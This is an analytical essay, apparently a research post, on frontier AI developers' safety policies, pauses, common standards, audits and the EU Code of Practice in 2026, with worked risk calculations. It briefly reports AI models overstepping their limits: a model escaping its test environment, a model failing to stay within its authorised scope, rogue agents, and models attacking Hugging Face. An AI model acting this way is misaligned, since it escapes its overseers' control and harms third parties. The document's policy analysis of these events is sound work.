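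A careful company's pause makes the world less safe only if the others keep going and what the company would have contributed by staying at the frontier outweighs the risk its own models would have added. Neither is certain. A pause might also alarm governments into acting. Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen", though it considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also made the change because the policy's highest levels of protection might have been impossible for one company to reach. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes the security needed against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

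#### What Anthropic promises alone, and what it recommends to everyone

The table compares Anthropic's own plans with its recommendations for the whole industry at three dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if no other developer does.

| AI systems that could… | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
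| replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | Show that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| carry out sabotage inside organisations that rely on them | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | Show that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
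| automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test the models' alignment | Show also that malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |

Most of Anthropic's plans are actions it will take, while most of its recommendations are results that developers should be able to demonstrate. Anthropic could therefore carry out every plan in the middle column and still not meet every recommendation in the right column. It expects to meet the recommendation on sabotage but does not guarantee that it will.

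An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them could require a delay, and both concern what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, which can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or have brought about a dramatic acceleration of AI progress:

- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
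- *Every relevant competitor is careful.* If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

The middle case is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or too secretive to judge. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that close races are the most dangerous kind. The policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay in this case, because one such competitor is enough to release it from the second commitment.

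This gap may soon matter. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration. It also doesn't seem to have the clear lead that the first commitment requires. According to *AI #195*, the 19 November issue of Zvi's newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and was three points behind on another.

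Anthropic can still pause when no commitment applies. Since April, it has said in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This is much weaker than a promise to pause, but it means the researcher's statement to Krishan, that Anthropic would consider pausing only if its competitors did, was incomplete.

#### A mixed assessment from GovAI

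Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They agree that the collective-action problem is real. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever act on its old commitment to pause, which had always included an exception, so they think less was lost than many critics do. They like the new Risk Reports partly because the reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

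They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals. And if it believes no company can solve the problem alone, they think it should push harder for regulation than it had.

Their overall verdict depends partly on how other developers respond. Many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they might start publishing reports like its new ones. Or they might use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything extra.

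### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

More fundamentally, critics object that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, speeds up the race it warns about. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety reputation to court investors and employees. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

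Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. People with such different aims are very unlikely to have signed for the same reason, so the number of signatories is poor evidence for any particular argument about the race.

The Future of Life Institute published a text supporting the statement, in which its chair, Max Tegmark, calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". Four months earlier, the institute's index had ranked Anthropic first on safety practices. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can take the best precautions in the industry and still do the most to make other developers hurry.

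The institute's evidence shows that Anthropic is moving fast, but it doesn't quite establish that Anthropic speeds up other developers. The institute cites Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors for a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", the large share of Anthropic's code that Claude now writes, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed. To show an effect on the others, we would need to know how fast they would have moved without Anthropic, for example from their decisions to bring training forward because of an Anthropic release.

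Amodei partly concedes the point, writing that a company can raise its competitors' standards with more force if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei had defended that record in October by listing costly decisions, including holding back its model Mythos for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. thezvi agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

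Amodei also rejects stopping altogether, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that powerful AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out.

Amodei's case for leading is weaker than his case for taking part. He admits in a footnote that a company that isn't ahead can still pull others upwards, though less powerfully. thezvi argues that it could then do much of the good from second or joint first place. Anthropic has not always been so open to this. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, lists among his complaints its comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

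In the nine-developer example, if Anthropic's own risk is 1%, its existence lowers the total risk only if it reduces the risk from each of the other eight by more than about an eighth. If its own risk is 0.5%, a reduction of about a sixteenth is enough. If its presence makes the others less safe, no precautions of its own can make up for that. So the disagreement is mostly about what the other eight would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

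### What other developers copied

The spread of safety frameworks is Anthropic's best evidence that it influences other developers. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and wrote in its review of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI did so that December, but Google DeepMind didn't adopt its own until 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic and days before the promises at the Seoul summit. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic.

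Companies may act alike because one copies another or because they all face the same pressure. OpenAI's framework is better evidence of imitation than Google DeepMind's because it came well before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind's could be a response to Anthropic, the summit or both. Frameworks published after the summit are weaker evidence of imitation, and those published since California and the EU began to require them are weaker still, although Anthropic's example also helped shape those rules.

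It is also hard to tell whether one developer's weakening of its standards leads others to do the same. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, and by July the AI Safety Index's reviewers had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped theirs as well. Anthropic's decision may have encouraged the others, but all four were also competing for the same customers under an American government that, in Anthropic's view, put competitiveness ahead of safety.

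Clauses about competitors show a similar pattern, since five other companies published theirs within about six months of Anthropic broadening its own. The order of events is as good a reason to blame Anthropic for spreading these exceptions as it is to credit it with spreading frameworks. Accepting only one of these conclusions would require evidence beyond the dates.

Several kinds of evidence would help:

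- **Arbitrary details.** Two companies might each decide to test for biological weapons. They are much less likely to invent the same unusual threshold or wording independently.
- **Exposure.** If Anthropic's influence works through hiring, as Amodei believes, companies that compete with it for staff should copy it more than equally capable companies elsewhere. At least three of the Chinese developers in the index had no published framework in July, which fits this account, but they also face different governments and customers.
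- **Costly parts.** A company under pressure to publish *something* can copy the form of a framework cheaply. As Stelling and colleagues found, a typical developer could score far higher just by adopting commitments that other companies have already made. Developers seem to have copied the idea of a framework much more than its strongest contents.
- **Stated reasons.** Records or testimony from inside a company could show whose example its managers had in mind.

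Embedded evaluators are a clearer case of imitation than frameworks, and they show that a practice can spread quickly but weaken as soon as companies have to carry it out. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to match that commitment. The summer's break-ins had put both companies under pressure to act, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose the same measure. By November OpenAI had let in what Zvi calls "somewhat embedded" evaluators. Zvi finds that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

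### The slowdowns of 2026

Several developers slowed down on their own in 2026, which gives us a chance to see how competitors respond.

| Developer and period | What it held back | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, as did a preview of Mythos |
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
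| OpenAI, from late September | Training of its most capable models, and the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of its next model | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence within hours |

OpenAI paused training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and moved resources to safety at the same time, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused training again in September after further trouble with its agents. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

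Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. He said no incident prompted this latest delay. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment first, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

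Anthropic told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check such schedules, but it believes this one did change, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The delay is only partial, however, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

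#### Did competitors wait, copy or race?

There is no public evidence that any competitor held back a release because another company had paused. This is weak evidence of racing, because a model released in November is largely the result of decisions made months earlier. Training start dates would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

Some evidence fits the idea that developers imitate each other's caution. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Amodei published his first call for a slower pace the next day, and by late October Anthropic had decided on its own delay. But Siddiqui links Altman's change of mind to former researchers' warnings, resignations and disclosures about rogue agents, and Anthropic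 was dealing with much the same problems. The two companies may have been responding to that summer's events more than to each other.

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's latest delay by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits would not slow any training now under way. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also describes the September pause as a real competitive setback and calls for shared standards. A company confident that others would copy its caution would have less need to ask for shared standards.

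The slowdowns also test Anthropic's claim that a company that pauses alone will fall behind. So far this hasn't happened. OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model, yet by mid-November its newest model was close to Anthropic's best. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and, by Amodei's estimate, probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But it later raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering in history. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning its latest delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches warns that index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

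These pauses were short, and Anthropic's argument is about longer ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, and six months would be twice that lead. The 2026 pauses therefore suggest that a leading company can pause alone for weeks without losing its lead, but they are much weaker evidence about a pause of a year.

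#### Has the industry's risk changed?

The direct effect of such a pause is small. If Anthropic were one of nine developers, each with a 1% annual risk, and the pause removed its risk entirely for six weeks, the industry's total risk for the year would fall from 8.6% to 8.5%. The actual reduction would be smaller, because Anthropic's existing models would remain in use during the pause. If the company used the time to halve its risk permanently, the total would fall to 8.2% every year, so what a developer does during a pause can matter more than the pause itself.

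Nobody has measured competitors' reactions, which could easily outweigh either figure. No developer publishes probabilities that we could compare before and after these slowdowns, and the AI Safety Index's latest evidence dates from 3 June, before most of them. The industry's risk may have fallen slightly because two leading companies strengthened their security and monitoring, or it may have risen because their models became more capable in the meantime.

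A better test may come in January, when Anthropic either starts pre-training or extends the delay. If a competitor then postpones its own training to reach a similar level of security, without an incident of its own and before any law requires it, that would be good evidence that caution spreads. If competitors instead bring their training forward to take advantage of the delay, Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally will look much stronger.

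## What common standards add to the inference

A common standard, meaning a rule on safety practice that applies to several developers, could make AI safer and make it easier to tell how safe AI is. If a rule required all of Anthropic's competitors to wait, nobody would have to guess whether they would copy its delay. Airline passengers know almost nothing about how their airline maintains its engines, but they are willing to board partly because every airline has to meet the same rules and somebody checks that it does.

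### The argument and its four premises

If every developer has to meet a standard, knowing the standard can replace knowing each developer. For this to show that the industry is safe, four things must be true:

1. **Coverage:** the standard applies to every developer whose models could cause the harm.
2. **Strictness:** a developer that meets the standard poses a low risk.
3. **Compliance:** developers do meet it.
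4. **A low total:** the low risks of the separate developers add up to a low risk for the industry.

A gap in coverage can undermine the argument even if everything else holds. Suppose, for illustration, that a standard keeps the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.1% for each of eight developers but doesn't cover a ninth, whose risk is 5%. The annual risk that at least one of the nine causes a catastrophe is then 5% or more.

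| Situation | Industry's total risk |
|---|---|
| Eight developers at 0.1%, one outside at 5% | 5.8% |
| The standard becomes ten times stricter for the eight | 5.1% |
| The ninth developer meets the original standard too | 0.9% |

Nearly all of the 5.8% comes from the ninth developer, which is outside the common standards, so tightening the rules for the others hardly helps. This gap matters less for everyday accidents if the ninth developer has few users, but more for deliberate misuse, because criminals can choose that developer.

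Strictness is harder to establish than coverage. Even if every developer obeyed a rule to publish a safety framework, we would still know little about the risk, because a developer can publish a bad framework. We would need evidence that developers who follow the standard cause less harm, but catastrophes are too rare to provide much.

Compliance has to be nearly universal. Suppose the standard covers all nine developers, and breaking it raises a developer's risk from 0.1% to 1%. If each developer has a one-in-ten chance of breaking it, the industry's total risk rises from 0.9% to 1.7%.

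Even full compliance doesn't guarantee a low total, since fifty developers at 0.1% would have a combined risk of 4.9%.

An alarming conclusion requires less evidence than a reassuring one. If one developer fully complied with the standard and still caused a disaster, then compliance is not enough to prevent disasters, and the other developers' compliance is no longer a reason to feel reassured about them.

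### The rules at the end of 2026

The table sets out five of the main instruments. A developer can fall under several of them at once.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that signed: sixteen at first, later twenty | Publish a safety framework and define intolerable risks | No designated body | None |
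| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, duties in force since August 2025 | The Act: providers of the most capable models on the EU market. The Code: those that sign | Assess and reduce severe risks before release, report incidents | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions | Under the Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026 |
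| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | State authorities, with no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, defined much as in California | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations |
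| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | The auditor and the board | None |

Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic backed.

#### Who is covered

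interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) distinguishes the voluntary commitments made at Seoul from the EU's Code, a tool for complying with binding law. Anyone who counts only signatures can therefore misjudge coverage in Europe. Meta refused to sign the Code, but the AI Act still applies to the models it offers there.

For the voluntary instruments, signatures are the only evidence available. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, seven signed at Seoul and five signed the White House accord. The European Commission's first list of signatories to the Code's safety chapter, in August 2025, included five of the nine. Mistral was on that list but had not signed the accord, while Meta had signed the accord but was not on the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none of the three.

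The accord also leaves out large American companies. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the accord's controls don't appear to apply to the broader AI industry.

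Legislators usually define coverage by size. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the duties for the most capable models would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations might soon cover hundreds of models. Raising the threshold would spare developers of harmless models, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Anthropic, in proposals The Decoder describes, expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall over time and wants the criteria reviewed every year. Those proposals would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. A small company that released a dangerous open-weight model could stay below both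 figures.

#### How strict the rules are

None of the five instruments sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Under the EU's Code, a developer writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it must justify them, and its framework must be "state-of-the-art". SB 53 punishes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. That turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives a developer a reason to promise less. A reader can't tell from these two texts how much risk a compliant developer poses.

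The accord is vaguer still. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it doesn't establish what an auditor must test. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their boards' committees will also "aim" to review compliance by the January date. The internal standards could differ between companies, and if they do, knowing one company's standards would reveal little about the others'.

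#### Whether developers comply

At least five signatories missed the deadline for publishing a framework, including Z.ai, which signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. They faced no consequences because the commitments carried no penalty.

Legal duties probably add more to the inference, but someone has to enforce them. The chairs of the EU Code of Practice wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, predicted that enforcement would be gradual and that the office would concentrate on some areas first. The Code's opening pages also state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act.

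OpenAI was subject to SB 53 and had signed the EU's Code when its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Either OpenAI broke those rules or the rules were not strict enough to prevent the attack. This is only modest evidence that the rules fail to protect against catastrophe, because the attack came nowhere near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

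### Inferring one model's safety from another's

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules, in two steps, for when a developer may infer that one model is safe because another is.

The developer needs a *safe reference model*, which has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received the report on it.
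- The developer can see enough of how the model works, what it can do and which safeguards it has.
- There is no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as *similarly safe or safer* if the developer has looked for materially different ways the harm could come about and foresees none, the model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, and no known difference between the two would materially increase the risk. The developer may ignore a negligible difference in scores, or a small gain in ability that adds no material risk, but it must leave a wide enough margin for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

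The talk published by FAR.AI gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it doesn't have to repeat all the work for each. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that a model that qualifies for this exemption doesn't need outside evaluators. Its developer may also not have to publish summaries of its framework and model report.

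These conditions make sense as rules of inference. They require similarity in the respects that affect the particular risk, so a model could meet them for biological weapons but not for hacking. They also make inference between companies difficult. The Code assumes a developer has enough visibility into its own models, and into other models for which it has everything it needs for a full assessment, including the weights. Google would rarely have all of this for a closed OpenAI model. It could download an open-weight model, but might not learn enough about training and safeguards from the weights alone.

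The conditions still have two weaknesses. A model that was on sale before the Code appeared can serve as a reference without having passed the full assessment, as long as nobody has good grounds to think it unsafe. Risk creep is also possible here, because the conditions don't rule out a chain in which a second model qualifies by comparison with the first, later completes the full process, and becomes the reference for a third.

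The Code makes it easier to apply evidence of danger from one company's model to another's than evidence of safety. A serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can oblige a developer to reassess its own framework. For this purpose, the developer need only assume, from public or private information, that the other model has materially similar abilities, tendencies and uses, and it doesn't need the weights. After the Hugging Face attack, a signatory with a model like OpenAI's would arguably have had to check whether its own framework was still adequate. The looser test for evidence of danger is justified because wrongly assuming that two models share a fault leads to an unnecessary review, whereas a developer that wrongly assumes its model is as safe as another may release something dangerous.

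#### Comparison with open-weight models

The Code also exempts a developer from the commitment to secure a model if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief who stole the weaker model would gain little that they couldn't already download for free.

This resembles the rule about similarly safe models, but it supports a conclusion about marginal risk rather than absolute risk. That rule requires the reference model to be acceptably safe, whereas no one has to find the open-weight model safe. The comparison therefore shows only that theft would add little to a danger that may already be high. Even that conclusion depends on how the developer compares the models, because a model that is weaker in general may be better at one dangerous task.

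Neither rule limits the industry's total risk, which can rise with every new model that qualifies.

### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries

AI's common standards are too new for anyone to know whether they work. Two older industries adopted common standards after disasters, with very different results.

In 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded later in the decade with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. Its members had to commit to the codes. At first the programme relied largely on firms' own reports of their progress and did not require outside inspections.

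*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, had improved faster than non-members. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could compare emissions between 1987 and 1996, allowing for each factory's size and line of business. Members did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than their peers had also been more likely to join. An outsider who took membership as a sign of good conduct would therefore have been misled. However, the study measured routine emissions, and the programme may have done more to prevent accidents like the one at Bhopal.

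In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the risk that another accident at any one plant could turn the public against all the operators.

INPO inspected plants with teams that included experienced staff from other operators. It kept the reports confidential, but the chief executives met every year and learned how their plants compared. A poor rating was embarrassing in front of colleagues and could raise the cost of insurance. INPO also needed the support of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the regulator shut the plant in 1987 after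 finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's leadership changed.

Rees credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement. The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than in the chemical case, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The regulator also became stricter over the same years.

| Feature | Chemical firms, 1990s | US nuclear operators | AI developers, late 2026 |
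|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone belongs | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders inspect on site | Not required | Yes, including staff from other plants | At a few developers |
| Falling behind has a cost | Very little | Reputation among peers, insurance, closure | Fines under some laws, nothing under the accord |
| One firm's disaster would hurt the others | To some extent | Severely | Probably severely |
| Members compete for customers | Yes | Hardly at all | Intensely |

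Nuclear operators feared a shared disaster, but universal membership, inspection and a regulator with the power to close a plant probably made the difference. AI developers share a reputation but mostly lack these features. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, treats the harm that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry as a collective-action problem. Each company would benefit if the others were careful but bears the cost of its own care, so fear of a shared disaster doesn't ensure good behaviour.

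Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. A nuclear operator in the 1980s typically sold electricity in its own territory, so it lost nothing by showing another utility how it ran its control room. An AI developer that showed a competitor how it operates might give away the methods that keep it ahead.

Some proposals are meant to reproduce the missing features. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would have the government require cover for catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that the major developers own together. Such an insurer could inspect developers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. American nuclear operators have a comparable arrangement, under which all of them must contribute if one has a very costly accident. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark instead suggests a body like FINRA, the organisation through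 which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Every developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Mark acknowledges that developers might still capture such a body, but thinks any form of regulation faces that danger.

### What a passed audit proves

Audits provide direct evidence about whether developers comply with common standards. They would be especially informative if one auditor applied the same test to every developer, because the results would then cover companies that had not volunteered favorable information.

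Passing an audit is stronger evidence of compliance when the audit would catch more violations. Suppose that each of nine developers independently has an 80% chance of complying with a standard, and that the audit never fails a compliant developer. Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Share of violators the audit catches | Chance that one developer complies, after a pass | Chance that all nine comply, after nine passes |
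|---|---|---|
| No audit | 80% | 13% |
| 10% | 82% | 16% |
| 70% | 93% | 52% |
| 95% | 99% | 89% |

An audit that catches 70% of violators gives a customer fairly good evidence about a single developer. But even if all nine developers pass, there is nearly a 50% chance that at least one of them is breaking the rules. A claim about the whole industry needs much better audits than a claim about one company.

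The accord is unlikely to produce nine comparable results. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. Two developers could each announce a pass after quite different tests. Companies that pick their own auditors may also prefer lenient ones.

The EU's Code has stricter terms. Outside evaluators must be qualified and independent, and according to the Future of Life Institute, developers must give them adequate access, for example to a model's internal workings and to versions with the fewest safeguards. But a developer is excused if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. This exception matters because the field has so few specialists that four of the largest developers had been using the same one.

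Embedded evaluators can catch things a periodic audit would miss, because they see how people work between inspections. Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". This overstates the similarity, since an external auditor can test controls without anything like an employee's access. A law could require such access, but it would also have to specify what evaluators may see and publish, because any company would want to protect its intellectual property, as Anthropic and OpenAI have.

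### If everyone follows the same flawed standard

A uniform standard can make all developers fail in the same way. AISI described the risky settings of its July hacking test as common practice in the field. If a standard had required those settings, developers that tested differently would have had to adopt them.

A common standard can make developers fail together, but this danger has to be weighed against how much the standard reduces each developer's risk. Suppose nine developers each have an independent 1% risk of failure. A standard cuts this to 0.2%, but it contains a flaw that has a 0.5% chance of making all nine fail at once.

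| | Without the standard | With the flawed standard |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer fails | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| All nine fail together | Practically zero | 0.5% |

With these illustrative figures, the standard is clearly better if a single failure would be irreversible. It could be worse if society can cope with one failure but not with nine.

Regulators can also reduce the chance of a shared flaw by requiring a result and letting developers choose how to achieve it. The EU's Code partly does this by recognising alternative methods that are more efficient and at least as safe. Having different auditors examine different companies could also help, though it would make their findings harder to compare. Standards also need regular revision. The chairs of the Code recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. AI can change a lot in two years, but Bengio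 and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

### If the standard certifies paperwork

A standard may also test how well a company writes documents. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, with one document for the law and the other "for real". This isn't necessarily deceptive, since a company may reasonably keep its legal duties separate from its wider ambitions. But someone who read only the legal document could miss much of what Anthropic intends to do.

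thezvi also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a developer would find hard to game if it wanted to. Insurance has had the same problem. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurers point to cases in which insurers encouraged box-checking or the hiding of information.

Paperwork has some value because a written promise makes it possible to prove a breach, and a false report can expose a company to penalties. The EU's Code requires developers to assess at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and to record any failures and the reasons for them. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days when critical infrastructure is affected, and keep detailed safety records for at least ten years. Investigators could later compare those records with what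 happened. That check is still much weaker than having somebody inside the company, because most of the records come from the developer.

Another safeguard is to keep companies liable for harm even when they have completed the required documents. Amodei argues for this, and thezvi agrees. A company that could defend itself in court by showing a completed checklist would have little reason to do more than complete it.

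### Amodei's principles for a law

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation on developers at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally and when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
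- **Testing and audits.** The government, or third parties it approves, would test models and audit developers. Authorities could block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** After a large advance, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the authorities could extend this.
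- **Standards that rise with capability.** Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safety or security was not adequate for its abilities.

A federal law on these lines would be a minimum in most areas, and states could go further.

Such a law would considerably strengthen the argument from standards. Approved auditors and embedded evaluators would make compliance easier to check. Rules on training and internal use would apply at a stage that release rules don't cover, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. Standards that rise with capability could make the law strict enough, but only once someone had decided what each capability level requires.

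An American law would have limited power over a developer in China whose model weights anyone can download, so coverage would remain incomplete. The waiting period would slow every covered developer, which might help. But authorities would judge each model separately, so nothing would limit the combined risk from all developers.

Critics want more than this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would make it easy to judge how strict the rules were for the systems it covered, because nobody would be allowed to build them. It would matter even more that every developer complied, since one that broke the ban might have no rivals and no inspectors.

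### What competitors may agree on

Developers could also write common standards themselves, and the accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to do so. But agreements between competitors can violate American antitrust law. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

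Much safety cooperation would probably pass that test. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Felstead suspects this limit may have come from fear of regulators. A coordinated pause is less likely to pass. If several developers agreed to stop work on a dangerous type of model until they had adequate safeguards, a court could see this as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead thinks such a pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. But even a small legal risk may deter companies from trying it.

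He suggests several remedies. A federal law already applies a more lenient antitrust test to joint research, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add a narrow exception for time-limited pauses that respond to a specific danger. It could also copy the antitrust exemption it created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

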